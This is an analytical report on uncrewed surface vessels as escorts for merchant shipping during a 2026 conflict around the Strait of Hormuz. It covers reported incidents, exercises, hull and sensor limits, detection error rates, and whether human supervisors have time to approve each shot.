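On 12 July the United States used Corsairs as weapons, and three hit a submarine and ship maintenance facility at the Bandar Abbas naval base. The Jerusalem Post's *US uses one‑way attack sea drones against Iran for first time* reports that CENTCOM called this the first time American forces had used sea drones in combat operations and said the night's strikes had reduced Iran's ability to attack commercial shipping.

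This was a strike on a port, not an escort, even if it helped merchant ships indirectly. Planners could choose the target in advance, and a maintenance facility doesn't move or get confused with fishing boats. The Corsair can run by itself or under remote supervision, and CENTCOM did not specify in its announcement which method the boat used for the final approach. The attack shows that Saronic's boats can reach a defended harbour in wartime, which is encouraging for a company that is also designing the boat for Pulling Guard. But it provides very little evidence about whether a supervisor could pick out an attacker in time.

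### Iran's attacks on the drones in September

Over five days in early September, Iran announced three actions against American uncrewed craft. State television said on 6 September that the IRGC had attacked a US uncrewed surface vessel trying to enter the Strait of Hormuz, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran attacks US naval drone following American strikes on tankers*. On 8 September the IRGC said it had captured a Dive-LD underwater drone made by the American company Anduril. On 10 September it said it had struck a Saildrone at the entrance to the strait.

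The claim about the underwater drone is the best supported. An Iranian outlet published close-up footage of it, and the US military confirmed that an underwater drone had malfunctioned during a survey. According to Reuters' *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*, the Pentagon said the drone was an older model that collected no sensitive data, but didn't say whether Iran had it.

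There is less evidence about the Saildrone. The IRGC gave a hull number, 5838, but did not say how it hit the boat or what condition the boat was in afterwards, according to Naval Today's *US Navy's USV hit in Strait of Hormuz, Iran reports* (2026). Xinhua's *Iran's IRGC says hit U.S. sea drone in Hormuz Strait* (2026) reports the IRGC's claim that a unit at Khasab in Oman now runs these boats because Iranian strikes had targeted the base in Bahrain. On 15 September Hawkins said that all of CENTCOM's surface drones "remain fully accounted for". This makes a capture unlikely, but a boat could be damaged or wrecked and still be accounted for.

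Hawkins was responding to a much deadlier incident on 14 September, when two small Iranian boats approached a Saildrone on surveillance near Larak Island, in the strait. An American aerial drone fired two missiles and destroyed both boats. A US official told Axios, as ANI relayed, that most of the people aboard had died and that they were IRGC members trying to steal the Saildrone. Iranian media called the vessels fishing boats, and a provincial official said several fishermen were missing (Toropin, 2026, *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats*).

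This is the clearest public case in the war of an armed uncrewed craft firing at boats during a patrol, though it was defending another uncrewed craft, not a merchant ship. The American account is plausible, since the IRGC had tried to take Saildrones before and had just claimed to have hit one. But fishermen might also try to tow a drone if they took it for an abandoned boat they could salvage, and the public accounts don't show who these men were.

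It is also unclear who approved the missiles. American armed drones normally have remote crews, so a person probably decided to fire, but neither Hawkins nor the official described how that decision was made. The crew would have had less at stake than the supervisor of an escort. A boat speeding towards a tanker may be minutes from killing people, whereas the worst that could happen here was the loss of a Saildrone. The military has long said that the technology on these boats is commercially available and not sensitive.

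The response was far more violent than in 2022, when the Navy recovered its drone without firing a shot after four hours. The main reason is presumably that the two countries were now at war. In both cases the drone couldn't protect itself and something else had to come to its aid.

### How the merchant ships were protected

Project Freedom, the American operation that began on 4 May, included uncrewed craft. CENTCOM's *U.S. Military Supports Launch of Project Freedom in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) lists "multi-domain unmanned platforms" alongside destroyers and aircraft. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, explained that this meant craft under the sea, on it and in the air. They seem to have been used mainly to watch, since Stephen N R calls them surveillance systems in *Inside Project Freedom*.

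Cooper also said that the United States was not formally escorting individual ships. DefenseScoop's *U.S. deploying ‘umbrella’ of defense and tech assets to shield ships* quotes him describing an "umbrella" over the whole strait. Merchant ships were to use a corridor along the coast of Oman, where American forces would defend them from attack. This was closer to patrol than to escort, although it served the same purpose.

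Iran tested the arrangement on the first day with cruise missiles, drones and small boats. Cooper said that Apache and Seahawk helicopters destroyed six small boats that were threatening commercial ships. This is the closest real case to the hypothetical boat racing towards a tanker, and crewed aircraft dealt with it. Cooper had made about a hundred trips through the strait and had typically seen packs of 20 to 40 small boats, so this attack was fairly small by local standards.

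Two American commercial ships also had US military security teams aboard, according to The Yeshiva World. Putting armed people on the ship is a much simpler answer to the problem of remote control, because they can see the water around them. Christopher Kent of DARPA wants to avoid a similar arrangement because he thinks insurers and ports would object to weapons on a merchant ship. Those objections may matter less for an American ship in wartime than for a foreign tanker on a routine voyage.

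The operation lasted about two days. *Trump Abruptly Pauses ‘Project Freedom’ Hormuz Shipping Operation as Iran Talks Advance* (Schuler, 2026) reports that when Trump paused the operation on 5 May, only two ships, both US-flagged, had made confirmed transits. More than 1,500 were still in the Gulf. Trump said Pakistan and other countries had asked for the pause and that talks with Iran were going well. NDTV's *US Unveiled Plan To Reopen Hormuz Hours Before Trump Shelved It* reports that he had also been warned the operation could widen the conflict.

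The New York Times later gave another reason for the halt. It reported that Saudi Arabia had refused the use of its airspace, forcing Washington to stop within 48 hours, according to Ynet's *Saudi pressed Trump to halt naval Hormuz mission* (2026). If that is right, the operation failed partly because it relied heavily on aircraft. Uncrewed boats wouldn't need Saudi airspace, but they would still need a harbour in the region and a government willing to let armed craft use it.

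A less visible effort replaced Project Freedom. Ships turned off the transponders that broadcast their position and kept close to the Omani coast, while the US military advised them and helped if necessary. When suspected Iranian fast boats approached one ship, helicopters drove them away, a person familiar with the transit told Bloomberg. On 2 June CENTCOM said its forces had shot down attack drones aimed at civilian mariners. Steve Wills, a naval expert at the Navy League, described the method as "distant but direct coverage", in which destroyers and early-warning aircraft watch the strait and pool what they detect.

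CENTCOM denied much of this at the time, saying on 26 May that US forces were not escorting commercial ships through the strait. Two weeks later, Trump announced that he had ordered a "secret mission" in May that had helped more than 200 ships get through (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Claims Covert U.S. Operation Helped 200 Ships Transit Hormuz*). Both statements can be true if "escort" means sailing beside a ship.

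The ceasefire collapsed in July. By September, warships were escorting tankers through the strait in daylight instead of at night, and about 40 commercial ships a day were passing under US protection and guidance, an official told Axios. At the end of November, CENTCOM put the total for recent months at more than 4,000 ships, according to Eurasia Review's *CENTCOM Forces Destroy Iranian Sea Drone In Strait Of Hormuz*.

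That total came in CENTCOM's announcement about an Iranian uncrewed boat on its way to lay mines. The Times of Israel's *US forces strike Iranian drone attempting to drop sea mines* (2026) reports that American forces saw the IRGC launch the boat on 29 November, and that a US military aircraft destroyed it with a precision munition before it laid any. Seeing the launch made identification much easier, because the forces knew who had sent the boat before they had to decide whether to hit it. An escort that first notices a boat four miles from a tanker doesn't have that information unless another aircraft or ship passes it on.

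Uncrewed boats have probably done more to threaten merchant ships in this war than to defend them. Iran had used sea drones against tankers in the Gulf at least twice by late March. Michael Connell of the Center for Naval Analyses says in Newsweek's *Iran’s Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly* (2026) that such craft are useful against merchant ships, which probably lack good defences against drones. He adds that they are cheap to run and expensive to stop. The 29 November strike fits that pattern, since the United States needed surveillance, an aircraft and a guided weapon to stop one small boat.

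### Exercises and patrols elsewhere

Exercises outside the Gulf have come closer to a full escort mission, mostly without weapons. In May 2026 the US Navy used two kinds of uncrewed boat in an exercise at the port of Douala in Cameroon. Operators ashore used Lightfish surveillance boats to find vessels playing attackers, then sent GARCs to intercept them, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Strengthens Maritime Security in Africa with Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026). Rear Admiral Kelly Ward, who commands the task force that ran the exercise, said such boats could escort valuable ships as well as protect ports.

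The division of labour in Cameroon is sensible because a slow boat can keep watch for a long time and a fast one can go out for a closer look, which a craft on a towline can't easily do. But the organisers had arranged for hostile vessels to be there. On a real patrol, the operators might wait weeks for a hostile vessel to appear, and would have to pick it out from boats doing nothing wrong.

In a June exercise in the Philippines, US Army soldiers used uncrewed boats to escort an Army transport ship carrying Philippine troops and vehicles. The boats went ahead of the ship as it approached the port of Casiguran, accompanying it from about six miles out, according to Army Times' *US Army tests autonomous boats during Philippine exercise* (2026). They steered themselves, looked for possible threats with their sensors and sent what they found to people on land.

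Those boats were scouts. A representative of a company that supported the exercise said the boats could "find, fix, target, kill, and confirm" and had cut a commander's decision process from hours to seconds. The Army's own description mentions only finding targets. Faster information improves a commander's judgment only if the commander uses the time saved to think instead of deciding within seconds.

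Australia's Bluebottle, the unarmed surveillance boat discussed earlier, works in a similar way over much longer distances. It can alert a navy to a suspicious vessel, but another ship or aircraft has to deal with it.

The US Navy fired weapons from uncrewed boats in summer 2026 during Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC), a large naval exercise off Hawaii. On 17 July one of the boats, a GARC, took part in sinking the Peleliu, a retired amphibious assault ship. Defense News describes this as the GARC's first live-fire exercise but doesn't name the weapon. An empty hulk is a very easy target, so the exercise mainly tested whether the equipment worked.

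The other firing at RIMPAC was more like an escort engagement. A Saildrone Surveyor, a larger relative of the Explorer, launched two Joint Air-to-Ground Missiles using target data for a craft that stood in for a fast attack boat, according to Lockheed Martin (2026). The Maritime Executive's *Saildrone Completes Missile Launch Test Aboard its Sail-Powered Surveyor* (2026) reports that another craft supplied the data. The aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt's strike group sent the launch order through a Navy system for firing weapons remotely, according to Navy Leaders' *USV test firing is stepping stone towards Spectre missile barge* (2026).

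In this engagement, one craft found the target, a second carried the missiles, and a separate group of people gave the order. This lets a navy put missiles on a boat that has no good view of the target. Whoever gives the order also depends on a sensor elsewhere, and would need to know how old its data is and whether the data still refers to the same target.

### Has an uncrewed craft fired to protect a merchant ship?

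| Craft and occasion | Armed? | What it did | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saildrone Explorers, Gulf and Red Sea, 2022 | No | Watched shipping; Iranian ships took three and let them go | Task Force 59 |
| GARCs, war with Iran, to late March 2026 | Not disclosed | Patrolled for more than 450 hours | US 5th Fleet |
| GARCs and Lightfish, Cameroon, May 2026 | No weapons reported | Found and intercepted simulated attackers | Operators ashore |
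| Corsair, off Oman, June 2026 | No weapons reported | Rescued two airmen | Task Force 59 |
| Army boats, Philippines, June 2026 | No weapons reported | Scouted ahead of a transport ship | Steered themselves; reported to people ashore |
| Three Corsairs, Bandar Abbas, July 2026 | Yes, as one-way attack boats | Hit a naval maintenance facility | US forces; method not disclosed |
| Saildrone Surveyor, RIMPAC 2026 | Yes, two missiles | Fired using data on a mock attack boat | People in a carrier strike group ordered the launch |
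| US aerial drone, near Larak Island, September 2026 | Yes, missiles | Destroyed two boats to protect a Saildrone | US forces, presumably a remote crew |
| Iranian minelaying boat, November 2026 | Yes, mines | US aircraft destroyed it before it laid any | IRGC |

No uncrewed boat in this record fired at an attacker to save a merchant ship. CENTCOM quickly announced the Corsair rescue and the Bandar Abbas attack as firsts, so it would probably have announced it if an uncrewed boat had saved a tanker. But its silence is weaker evidence because in late May it was denying that it was helping merchant ships at all.

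What uncrewed aircraft have done is less certain. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Project Freedom had more than 100 crewed and uncrewed aircraft guarding the corridor around the clock, according to JNS's *Trump pauses Hormuz escort plan amid Iran talks* (2026). The September strike shows that at least one armed drone was over the strait later in the war. CENTCOM didn't say what shot down the attack drones on 2 June, or whether the aircraft that destroyed the minelayer had a crew. An uncrewed aircraft may well have fired to protect merchant shipping without anyone announcing it.

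There is no public evidence that any of these craft chose and attacked a target without human approval, but there is also little evidence that a person approved each shot. The public record shows where the order came from for only one firing, the Surveyor's launch at the RIMPAC exercise. The US military has published much less about the decision behind the September strike, in which people died, than a company has published about a test.

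## What are the craft and their sensors unable to do?

The public record doesn't show an uncrewed boat staying beside a merchant ship for a whole voyage. Small boats tend to be either fast or able to stay at sea for a long time. In June 2025 NIWC Atlantic, a US Navy engineering centre, launched a Lightfish surveillance boat from South Carolina to cross the Atlantic. The Lightfish can stay at sea long enough for such a trip because it travels slowly, so a tanker would soon leave it behind.

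### Keeping up with the ship

Much of the problem is hull length. A moving boat makes a wave at its bow, and the wave gets longer as the boat speeds up. Once the wave is as long as the hull, the boat has to climb it to go faster. As a rule of thumb, the speed in knots at which this happens is 1.34 times the square root of the hull's length in feet, or about 6.6 knots for a 24-foot boat like Saronic's Corsair. To keep up with a bulk carrier at 14 knots, the Corsair would have to skim over the water for the entire voyage, burning a lot of fuel and slamming into waves.

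At 14 knots the Corsair would cover its advertised range of 1,000 nautical miles in about three days, if it could get that range at that speed. A tanker takes about three weeks to sail from the Gulf to Japan, so a Corsair escorting it would have to refuel at least six times.

Longer hulls handle rough seas better. DARPA built the 180-foot Defiant to sail with nobody aboard and to work normally in sea state 5, when waves are about 2.5 to 4 metres high. The largest of those waves would be nearly as high as a five-metre GARC is long. DARPA says Defiant has reached nearly 20 knots and has taken on water, as a stand-in for fuel, from another vessel at sea. But at 240 tonnes it is a small ship, and a navy could not provide one for every tanker.

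An escort also needs speed to spare. A GARC at 22 knots is only eight knots faster than a 14-knot tanker, so it would need seven and a half minutes to get one nautical mile ahead. In that time, a boat attacking from ahead at 25 knots would get almost five nautical miles closer to the tanker. A Corsair at 35 knots would need just under three minutes to gain the same mile.

### Problems on a towline

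Towing removes the fuel problem but adds others. The pull on the line rises roughly with the square of speed, so towing at a container ship's 24 knots takes about three times the pull needed at 14. The extra pull would barely affect the ship's engines, but it would strain the line and its fittings. A towed boat also tends to swing from side to side, and to surge forward on waves, so that the line goes slack and then jerks tight. If the ship slows suddenly, the boat can run into its stern. Christopher Kent of DARPA gave no figures for drag or swing when he discussed the towed escort.

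On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed craft out of a California harbour for a US Navy test when the craft's engine started. The craft accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy's preliminary finding was that the craft had received an "inadvertent command". The Navy didn't say whether the command came from a person or a malfunction.

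The same thing could happen behind a tanker if the towed escort has its own engine, as Annati expects it will. The boat could foul the tanker's propeller or, with missiles aboard, hit the hull, though it wouldn't capsize the tanker. Locking the boat's engine during the tow would prevent this, but the boat might then drift if the line broke.

### Breakdowns with nobody aboard

In July 2025, during another Navy test off California, a Corsair stopped unexpectedly. While operators were trying to fix its software, a GARC hit it at speed. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision Off California* describes the GARC hitting a wave, rising out of the water and riding over the Corsair's foredeck. The GARC then seemed to continue on its course.

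A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on a mix of software failures and human error, according to a Reuters investigation published in Dawn as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). The failures included poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside companies. After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract of nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software. L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety.

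Software from another company, Anduril, has also caused trouble. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), a machine-written summary of press reports, describes uncrewed boats that stopped responding to commands in a Navy exercise. Military reports warned that people could die if the fault wasn't fixed. Anduril responded that failures are part of development.

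These accidents happened in tests, which are partly meant to find such faults. Both the GARC and the Corsair later served in the war with Iran, so the faults didn't make them useless. But a GARC also broke down in the region in 2026, and there are no public breakdown rates for either boat.

Even a low breakdown rate matters on a long voyage. A boat with a 5% chance of breaking down each day would have only a 36% chance of lasting 20 days. At 1% a day, the chance would be 82%. An engineer on a crewed ship can often clear a blocked filter or bypass a broken pump. On an uncrewed boat, the same fault can leave the merchant ship without an escort until help arrives.

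### How far can a camera see?

The Earth's curve limits what any camera can see. The line of sight from a camera to the horizon just touches the Earth's surface, where it makes a right angle with the Earth's radius. If *R* is the radius, *h* the camera's height and *d* the distance to the horizon, Pythagoras gives:

d² = (R + h)² − R² = 2Rh + h²

The h² is tiny compared with 2Rh, so *d* is very nearly the square root of 2Rh. With a radius of 6,371 km and the height in metres, this comes to 3.57 km times the square root of the height. A target that sticks up above the water is visible from beyond the horizon, by a distance that the same formula gives for the target's own height. The total is therefore:

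distance in km ≈ 3.57 × (√camera height + √target height)

A camera three metres up can see the top of a boat one metre high from up to about 10 km (5.3 nautical miles) away. A drone at 100 metres can see it from up to about 39 km (21 nautical miles). These distances leave out the slight downward bending of light by air, which adds about 8%. The horizon of 3.6 nautical miles given earlier for a three-metre camera includes this bending and is the distance to the water's surface.

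A drone has to fly four times as high to double the distance to its own horizon. This calculation assumes a flat sea. In two-metre waves, a boat one metre high repeatedly disappears into the troughs, and the waves repeatedly block the view from a low camera.

### From a dot to a fishing boat

A camera can have a clear line of sight to a boat without showing what it is. Suppose a camera takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees. At 10 km, each pixel covers six metres, so a small boat coming straight at the camera, perhaps 2.5 metres wide, fills less than half a pixel. If the camera zooms in to two degrees, the boat is about 14 pixels wide, which may be enough to tell it from a buoy. But the camera then sees only 1/180 of the horizon, and a few degrees of roll will push the boat out of the picture unless the mount is stabilised.

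*Aerial Maritime Vessel Detection and Identification* (2025) describes software that had to pick out a target boat from one or two decoys in drone footage from a 2023 competition in Abu Dhabi. The boats took up an average of 0.65% of the picture in one set of images and 0.37% in the other. When the software found a match, it sent the evidence to a person to confirm or reject. If the person confirmed the match, the drone flew closer for another look. Choosing among two or three boats is much easier than sorting the traffic in the Strait of Hormuz.

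Ripples, clouds and wakes in infrared images easily cause detection software to miss boats and make false detections, according to *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026). Combining infrared with ordinary cameras helps because each works in some conditions where the other performs poorly. Glare off the water can hide a boat from an ordinary camera, and the Gulf's haze and dust reduce the range of both kinds of camera.

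Software that detects boats can learn to look for the wake instead of the hull, because a moving boat's wake is often larger and easier to see. *Hull First, Wake Second* (2026) explains that such software can miss slow or stationary boats and mistake waves and reflections for vessels. It could miss fishermen stopped at their nets, whom a supervisor would want to know about before firing at anything nearby.

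### How often does the software get it wrong?

*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026), a Duke University study of cameras that protect ports, provides the most useful error rates. Reifschneider trained three detectors on 25,262 images of vessels. The detectors found undisguised uncrewed attack boats 91–96% of the time and labeled them correctly 84–96% of the time.

Those results are good, but the detectors would probably work less well with an escort's camera. The test images were taken from shore, where a camera can be high and steady. Only 261 images showed uncrewed attack boats, and most of those were used to train the detectors, so few were left for the test.

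Disguise is a bigger problem. Houthi forces in the Red Sea have used fishing boats as explosive craft, some with dummies aboard to look like a crew. A camera that correctly labels such a boat "fishing boat" still misses the threat. Reifschneider therefore tested a second check, which uses radar to measure a boat's speed and how quickly it is approaching the port. The software raises an alarm if either is unusual for the type of boat the camera identified.

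Reifschneider had no recordings of real attacks and instead replaced the last part of ordinary boats' recorded voyages with a simulated attack. When a supposed pleasure boat headed straight for the port at 15 to 20 knots from within four nautical miles, the closing-speed check caught it 94–95% of the time, compared with about 12% for a check on speed alone.

The two checks together raised false alarms in 4.9% of encounters with harmless vessels and 12.3% of those with pleasure boats. If an escort met 1,000 harmless boats for every attacker, it would raise 49 false alarms at the lower rate and, about 95% of the time, one real one. Roughly one alarm in 50 would then be genuine, or about one in 130 at the rate for pleasure boats. An alarm would give a supervisor reason to look more closely, but would not by itself justify firing.

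No fishing boat set off a false alarm, but the study included few fishing boats. Its harmless voyages came from a week of transponder data off the US coast. Many small boats in the Gulf don't carry transponders, and an open fishing skiff with a large outboard engine may move more like an American pleasure boat than an American trawler. The false-alarm rate in the Gulf could be considerably higher.

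The method may also be hard to use on a towed escort because a tanker, unlike a port, moves, and boats cross its path all the time for ordinary reasons. The check also needs radar, and DARPA prefers sensors that give off little or no signal. A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so it is a weak substitute for radar in measuring how fast a boat is closing.

Human watchers also miss things. Reifschneider cites an experiment in which two-thirds of people watching simulated security cameras missed an obvious event in the area they were attending to. Experienced watchers did no better than novices. Software is useful for searching because it does not tire, even if it is poor at judging what a boat's crew intends.

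### What the Navy told the Senate

In April 2026, Rebecca Gassler, who runs the US Navy's purchasing of robotic systems, told senators that the technology had matured and "the constraint is no longer engineering". She said the difficulty was adopting it quickly enough (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, 2026). Nobody at the hearing mentioned the 2025 accidents.

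The Navy had by then cancelled the Modular Attack Surface Craft competition, the plan for larger missile boats described earlier, and replaced it with a broader family of medium-sized uncrewed vessels. Companies must demonstrate these vessels at sea before they can win production contracts. In their written statement to the committee, *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, Gassler and Trinque (2026) expected the first of these in fiscal 2027, which ends in September of that year.

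The statement is more cautious than Gassler's remark about engineering. It describes uncrewed vessels as "not standalone assets", and crewed ships are expected to keep command of them in the hardest combat conditions. New frigates would take the missions that need a crew. Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, who sets requirements for surface ships, also told the senators that the Littoral Combat Ship project, an earlier attempt at a warship with interchangeable equipment, "collapsed under its own weight" because the Navy had combined new ships, new systems and a new way of swapping equipment. This time the Navy wants companies to put systems that already work into shipping containers.

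Michael Klare, a security scholar, said in Responsible Statecraft's *Are killer robot boats coming to save us?* that the larger craft were not ready to join real forces in combat. Smaller boats have served in the Gulf, but that doesn't show that the larger ones are ready. Jack Dougherty, whose company operates uncrewed vessels, told Riviera in 2026 that supervised craft already do useful commercial work. But he said full autonomy in complex surroundings was "not a current-day commercial reality", partly because difficult navigation takes judgment. This admission is somewhat more credible because Dougherty has an interest in promoting the technology.

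Gassler's claim is probably right for hulls, engines and routine steering, but it is harder to accept for the software that has to identify who is nearby and what they want.

### How many shots would it have?

A small boat can't carry many weapons. The Corsair's advertised payload is about 1,000 pounds, according to Army Recognition. If the launcher, sensors and computers take half of that, 500 pounds are left, enough for five Hellfire missiles at about 100 pounds each. Guided 2.75-inch rockets weigh about a third as much, so the boat could carry perhaps 14. If 80% of the shots hit, the Hellfires would stop four boats on average, and the rockets would stop about eleven.

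Even the six boats that helicopters destroyed on the first day of Project Freedom would have outnumbered the Hellfires, and nobody is aboard to reload. A pack of 40, like the largest that Admiral Cooper has typically seen in the strait, would be a saturation attack, with more boats than the defence could handle even if every shot hit. The towed boat may be larger than the Corsair, but its launcher would still be tiny compared with a destroyer's, which holds 90 or more large missiles.

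### Which threats could it stop?

| Threat | Could a small armed escort stop it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pirates in a skiff | Usually | They are slow enough to watch, and a warning may be enough |
| A few explosive boats | Probably | This is the main threat the towed escort is designed for |
| Dozens of boats at once | No | It would run out of shots |
| Slow propeller-driven drones | Some | It needs missiles that can hit aircraft, and early detection |
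| Anti-ship cruise missiles | Very unlikely | They fly low and fast, and need better radar and faster interceptors |
| Ballistic missiles | No | They fall at several times the speed of sound |
| Sea mines | No | Cameras can't see a mine underwater |
| Underwater drones | No | Finding them takes sonar |

A craft towed behind a merchant ship is poorly placed to deal with mines, because the ship reaches them first. The US Navy uses separate uncrewed boats for minehunting and received the first three production models in April 2025, according to The Cipher Brief's *Charting a Path for an Unmanned U.S. Navy Fleet*. Until then, helicopters and ships with crews of more than 80 did the work. Uncrewed craft suit minehunting very well because they keep sailors out of the minefield, but an escort can't hunt mines while accompanying a ship.

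Some tasks need people, however good the sensors are. An uncrewed boat with missiles can stop a suspicious dhow, but it can't board it, open the hold, check the crew's papers or arrest anyone. It also can't do much for survivors after it fires. The airmen a Corsair rescued in June could climb aboard, but a badly wounded fisherman might not be able to. A navy that wants to search ships or take prisoners will still need a crewed vessel close enough to send a boarding team.

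### What would it cost?

Cost comparisons depend on what they include. Gassler told the senators that about $6.2 billion would buy roughly 70 medium-sized uncrewed vessels, or $89 million each. That price is high for a simple boat, but it includes operating costs. The Navy assumes each vessel lasts five years, so the annual cost is about $18 million per vessel. The containers of weapons and sensors have a separate budget of $1.5 billion, which also covers equipment for frigates and other ships.

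A new destroyer costs about $2.5 billion, or about $71 million a year over a 35-year life, before the Navy pays for crew, fuel or maintenance. One destroyer therefore costs more per year than four medium uncrewed vessels that last five years each, and the difference grows if they last ten. But a destroyer also carries a powerful radar and people who can board a ship, so four uncrewed vessels don't replace it.

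Ukraine's small attack boats cost about $250,000 each, while American ones can cost as much as a few million dollars, according to Dawn. The prices differ partly because operators steer most Ukrainian boats remotely, whereas the United States wants boats that need fewer operators because they can move in swarms without human command.

Kent claimed that the towed escort would cost "pennies on the dollar" but gave no calculation. At an assumed $3 million per boat, giving one to each of the 85 ships that passed through Hormuz on a normal day would cost $255 million, about a tenth of the price of one destroyer. Light missiles cost very roughly $100,000 to $300,000 each, so six per boat would add $51 million to $153 million. Drones, spare boats, repairs and supervisors would add more.

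Even double the total would be far below the price of the destroyers needed to escort the same traffic. DARPA is right that providing a high-end warship for every merchant ship is "economically unsustainable". But the saving would be much smaller wherever the Navy still had to keep destroyers nearby to stop missiles.

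## Is there time for a person to approve each shot?

A supervisor who is already watching usually has time to approve a shot at a single fast boat. There is much less time if several boats attack at once, and almost none if the threat is a missile. The time available starts when the escort can identify a target, which is often long after it first detects one.

### A time budget

The time available depends on how far the target travels between the point where the escort identifies it and the last point where the escort can safely stop it:

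time available = (identification distance − last safe stopping distance) ÷ closing speed

Suppose a boat heads for a tanker at 40 knots, or 20.6 metres per second. The escort identifies it at 2,000 metres and has to stop it by 500 metres. The boat covers the intervening 1,500 metres in about 73 seconds.

The 2,000-metre distance is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a good camera. At that distance, with the two-degree zoom described earlier, a boat 2.5 metres wide would appear about 70 pixels wide, and a person standing in it about 14. In daylight, that may be enough to see that someone is aboard, but not to tell a fisherman from a dummy.

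The supervisor might have 42 of the 73 seconds to decide whether to fire. This assumes that the link delays the video and the firing command by two seconds in total, that the weapon takes four seconds to launch and hit, and that a radio call and a siren take another 25 seconds to give the people in the boat a fair chance to respond. If the supervisor wants time for a second shot in case the first misses, about 30 seconds remain for the decision.

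The tanker's own movement also changes the time available. If the tanker is doing 14 knots, the 73 seconds shrink to 54 when the boat comes from dead ahead and grow to 112 when it has to chase from behind.

The table uses the same distances for an attack drone and a cruise missile. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives a speed of around 1,100 km/h for cruise missiles used by the Houthis in Yemen.

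| Target | Speed | Time from 2,000 m to 500 m | Left for the decision | Can a person approve each shot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast boat | 40 knots | 73 seconds | 42 seconds | Yes, for one boat |
| Propeller-driven attack drone | 100 knots | 29 seconds | 23 seconds | Only just |
| Sea-skimming cruise missile | 1,100 km/h | 5 seconds | Less than nothing | No |

The drone is two and a half times as fast as the boat, but it leaves more than half as much time to decide whether to fire, because it has nobody aboard and so no time is spent on warnings.

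In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), 32 gamers and ship navigators supervised simulated vessels and stepped in when something went wrong. They did worse when they had 20 seconds to act rather than 60, when they supervised three vessels rather than one, and when they had no software to help them decide. Watching for 30 minutes instead of five affected their boredom but made little difference to their performance. That is mildly reassuring, but a real watch lasts many times longer, and judging whether a stranger means to attack is probably harder than taking control of a ship.

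### How many craft can one person supervise?

The usual way to estimate this is a measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced it along with neglect time, the time a robot can go without attention before its performance falls too low. Interaction time is how long the person needs to bring the robot back up to standard. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give the formula:

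fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

While one robot runs by itself, the person can attend to as many others as fit into its neglect time. The "plus one" is the first robot. If each escort needs one minute of attention after every ten minutes alone, one supervisor can manage eleven on a quiet patrol.

Eleven is an upper limit, because a person who gives a minute each to eleven craft in every eleven-minute cycle never stops working. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people did much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying below 70% would lower the limit to seven craft.

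One supervisor can run out of time when several boats attack at once. Suppose that each boat takes 30 seconds to judge and that software sends the warnings, so they take none of the supervisor's time. One person could then judge only two boats in 73 seconds, and a third would reach the 500-metre line before the supervisor had finished judging it. The six boats that threatened merchant ships on the first day of Project Freedom would have needed three supervisors if they had all come at once.

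According to Crandall and colleagues, one person can manage a mixed group of robots only if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with all the others. If an escort under attack can wait only 40 seconds, a supervisor who spends a minute on another craft will return to it too late. So a person who could manage seven escorts through a quiet night could be unable to manage two when one is attacked.

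The formula also assumes that the robots are independent, but escorts in the same convoy are not, because an attacker can attack several ships at once or send decoys towards one ship to occupy the supervisor before attacking another.

### Waiting for the supervisor

Cummings and Mitchell thought the original formula was too optimistic because it ignores the time a vehicle spends waiting for a person to notice it. They added that waiting time to the interaction time:

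fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In one experiment, 12 people, most of them military officers or trainees, each supervised four simulated armed drones attacking air defences. The drones flew themselves. The participants changed plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, armed and fired the weapons. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven changes of plan and one with 13.

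Once a participant had selected a drone with a problem, solving it took 81.5 seconds on average. That is longer than the 73-second window, although replanning a mission is harder than answering yes or no. When two drones needed help at once, the second typically waited another 35 seconds. The longest delays came when nobody noticed the problem. These averaged 264 seconds and made up most of the waiting in both sessions. Including all the waiting reduced the predicted number of drones one person could manage in the busy session by 36% to 67%.

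In the human-veto version of the experiment, the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the participant stopped it within 30 seconds. This version had the smallest drop in capacity, 36%, so a veto saved time. But the capacity figures measure how promptly the drones got attention, not whether people vetoed the right shots. The differences between versions are also uncertain because only three participants used each one.

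In another version, participants received advice on avoiding busy periods and became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. An escort's software could distract a supervisor in the same way if it kept suggesting better patrol routes while a boat was approaching.

### From eight robots to a hundred

Earlier experiments mostly found that one person could control at most about ten robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a search task in which the benefit of adding robots tailed off after about eight, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites work that puts the limit at eight to twelve. Rules can set a lower limit. US civil rules allow a person to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026).

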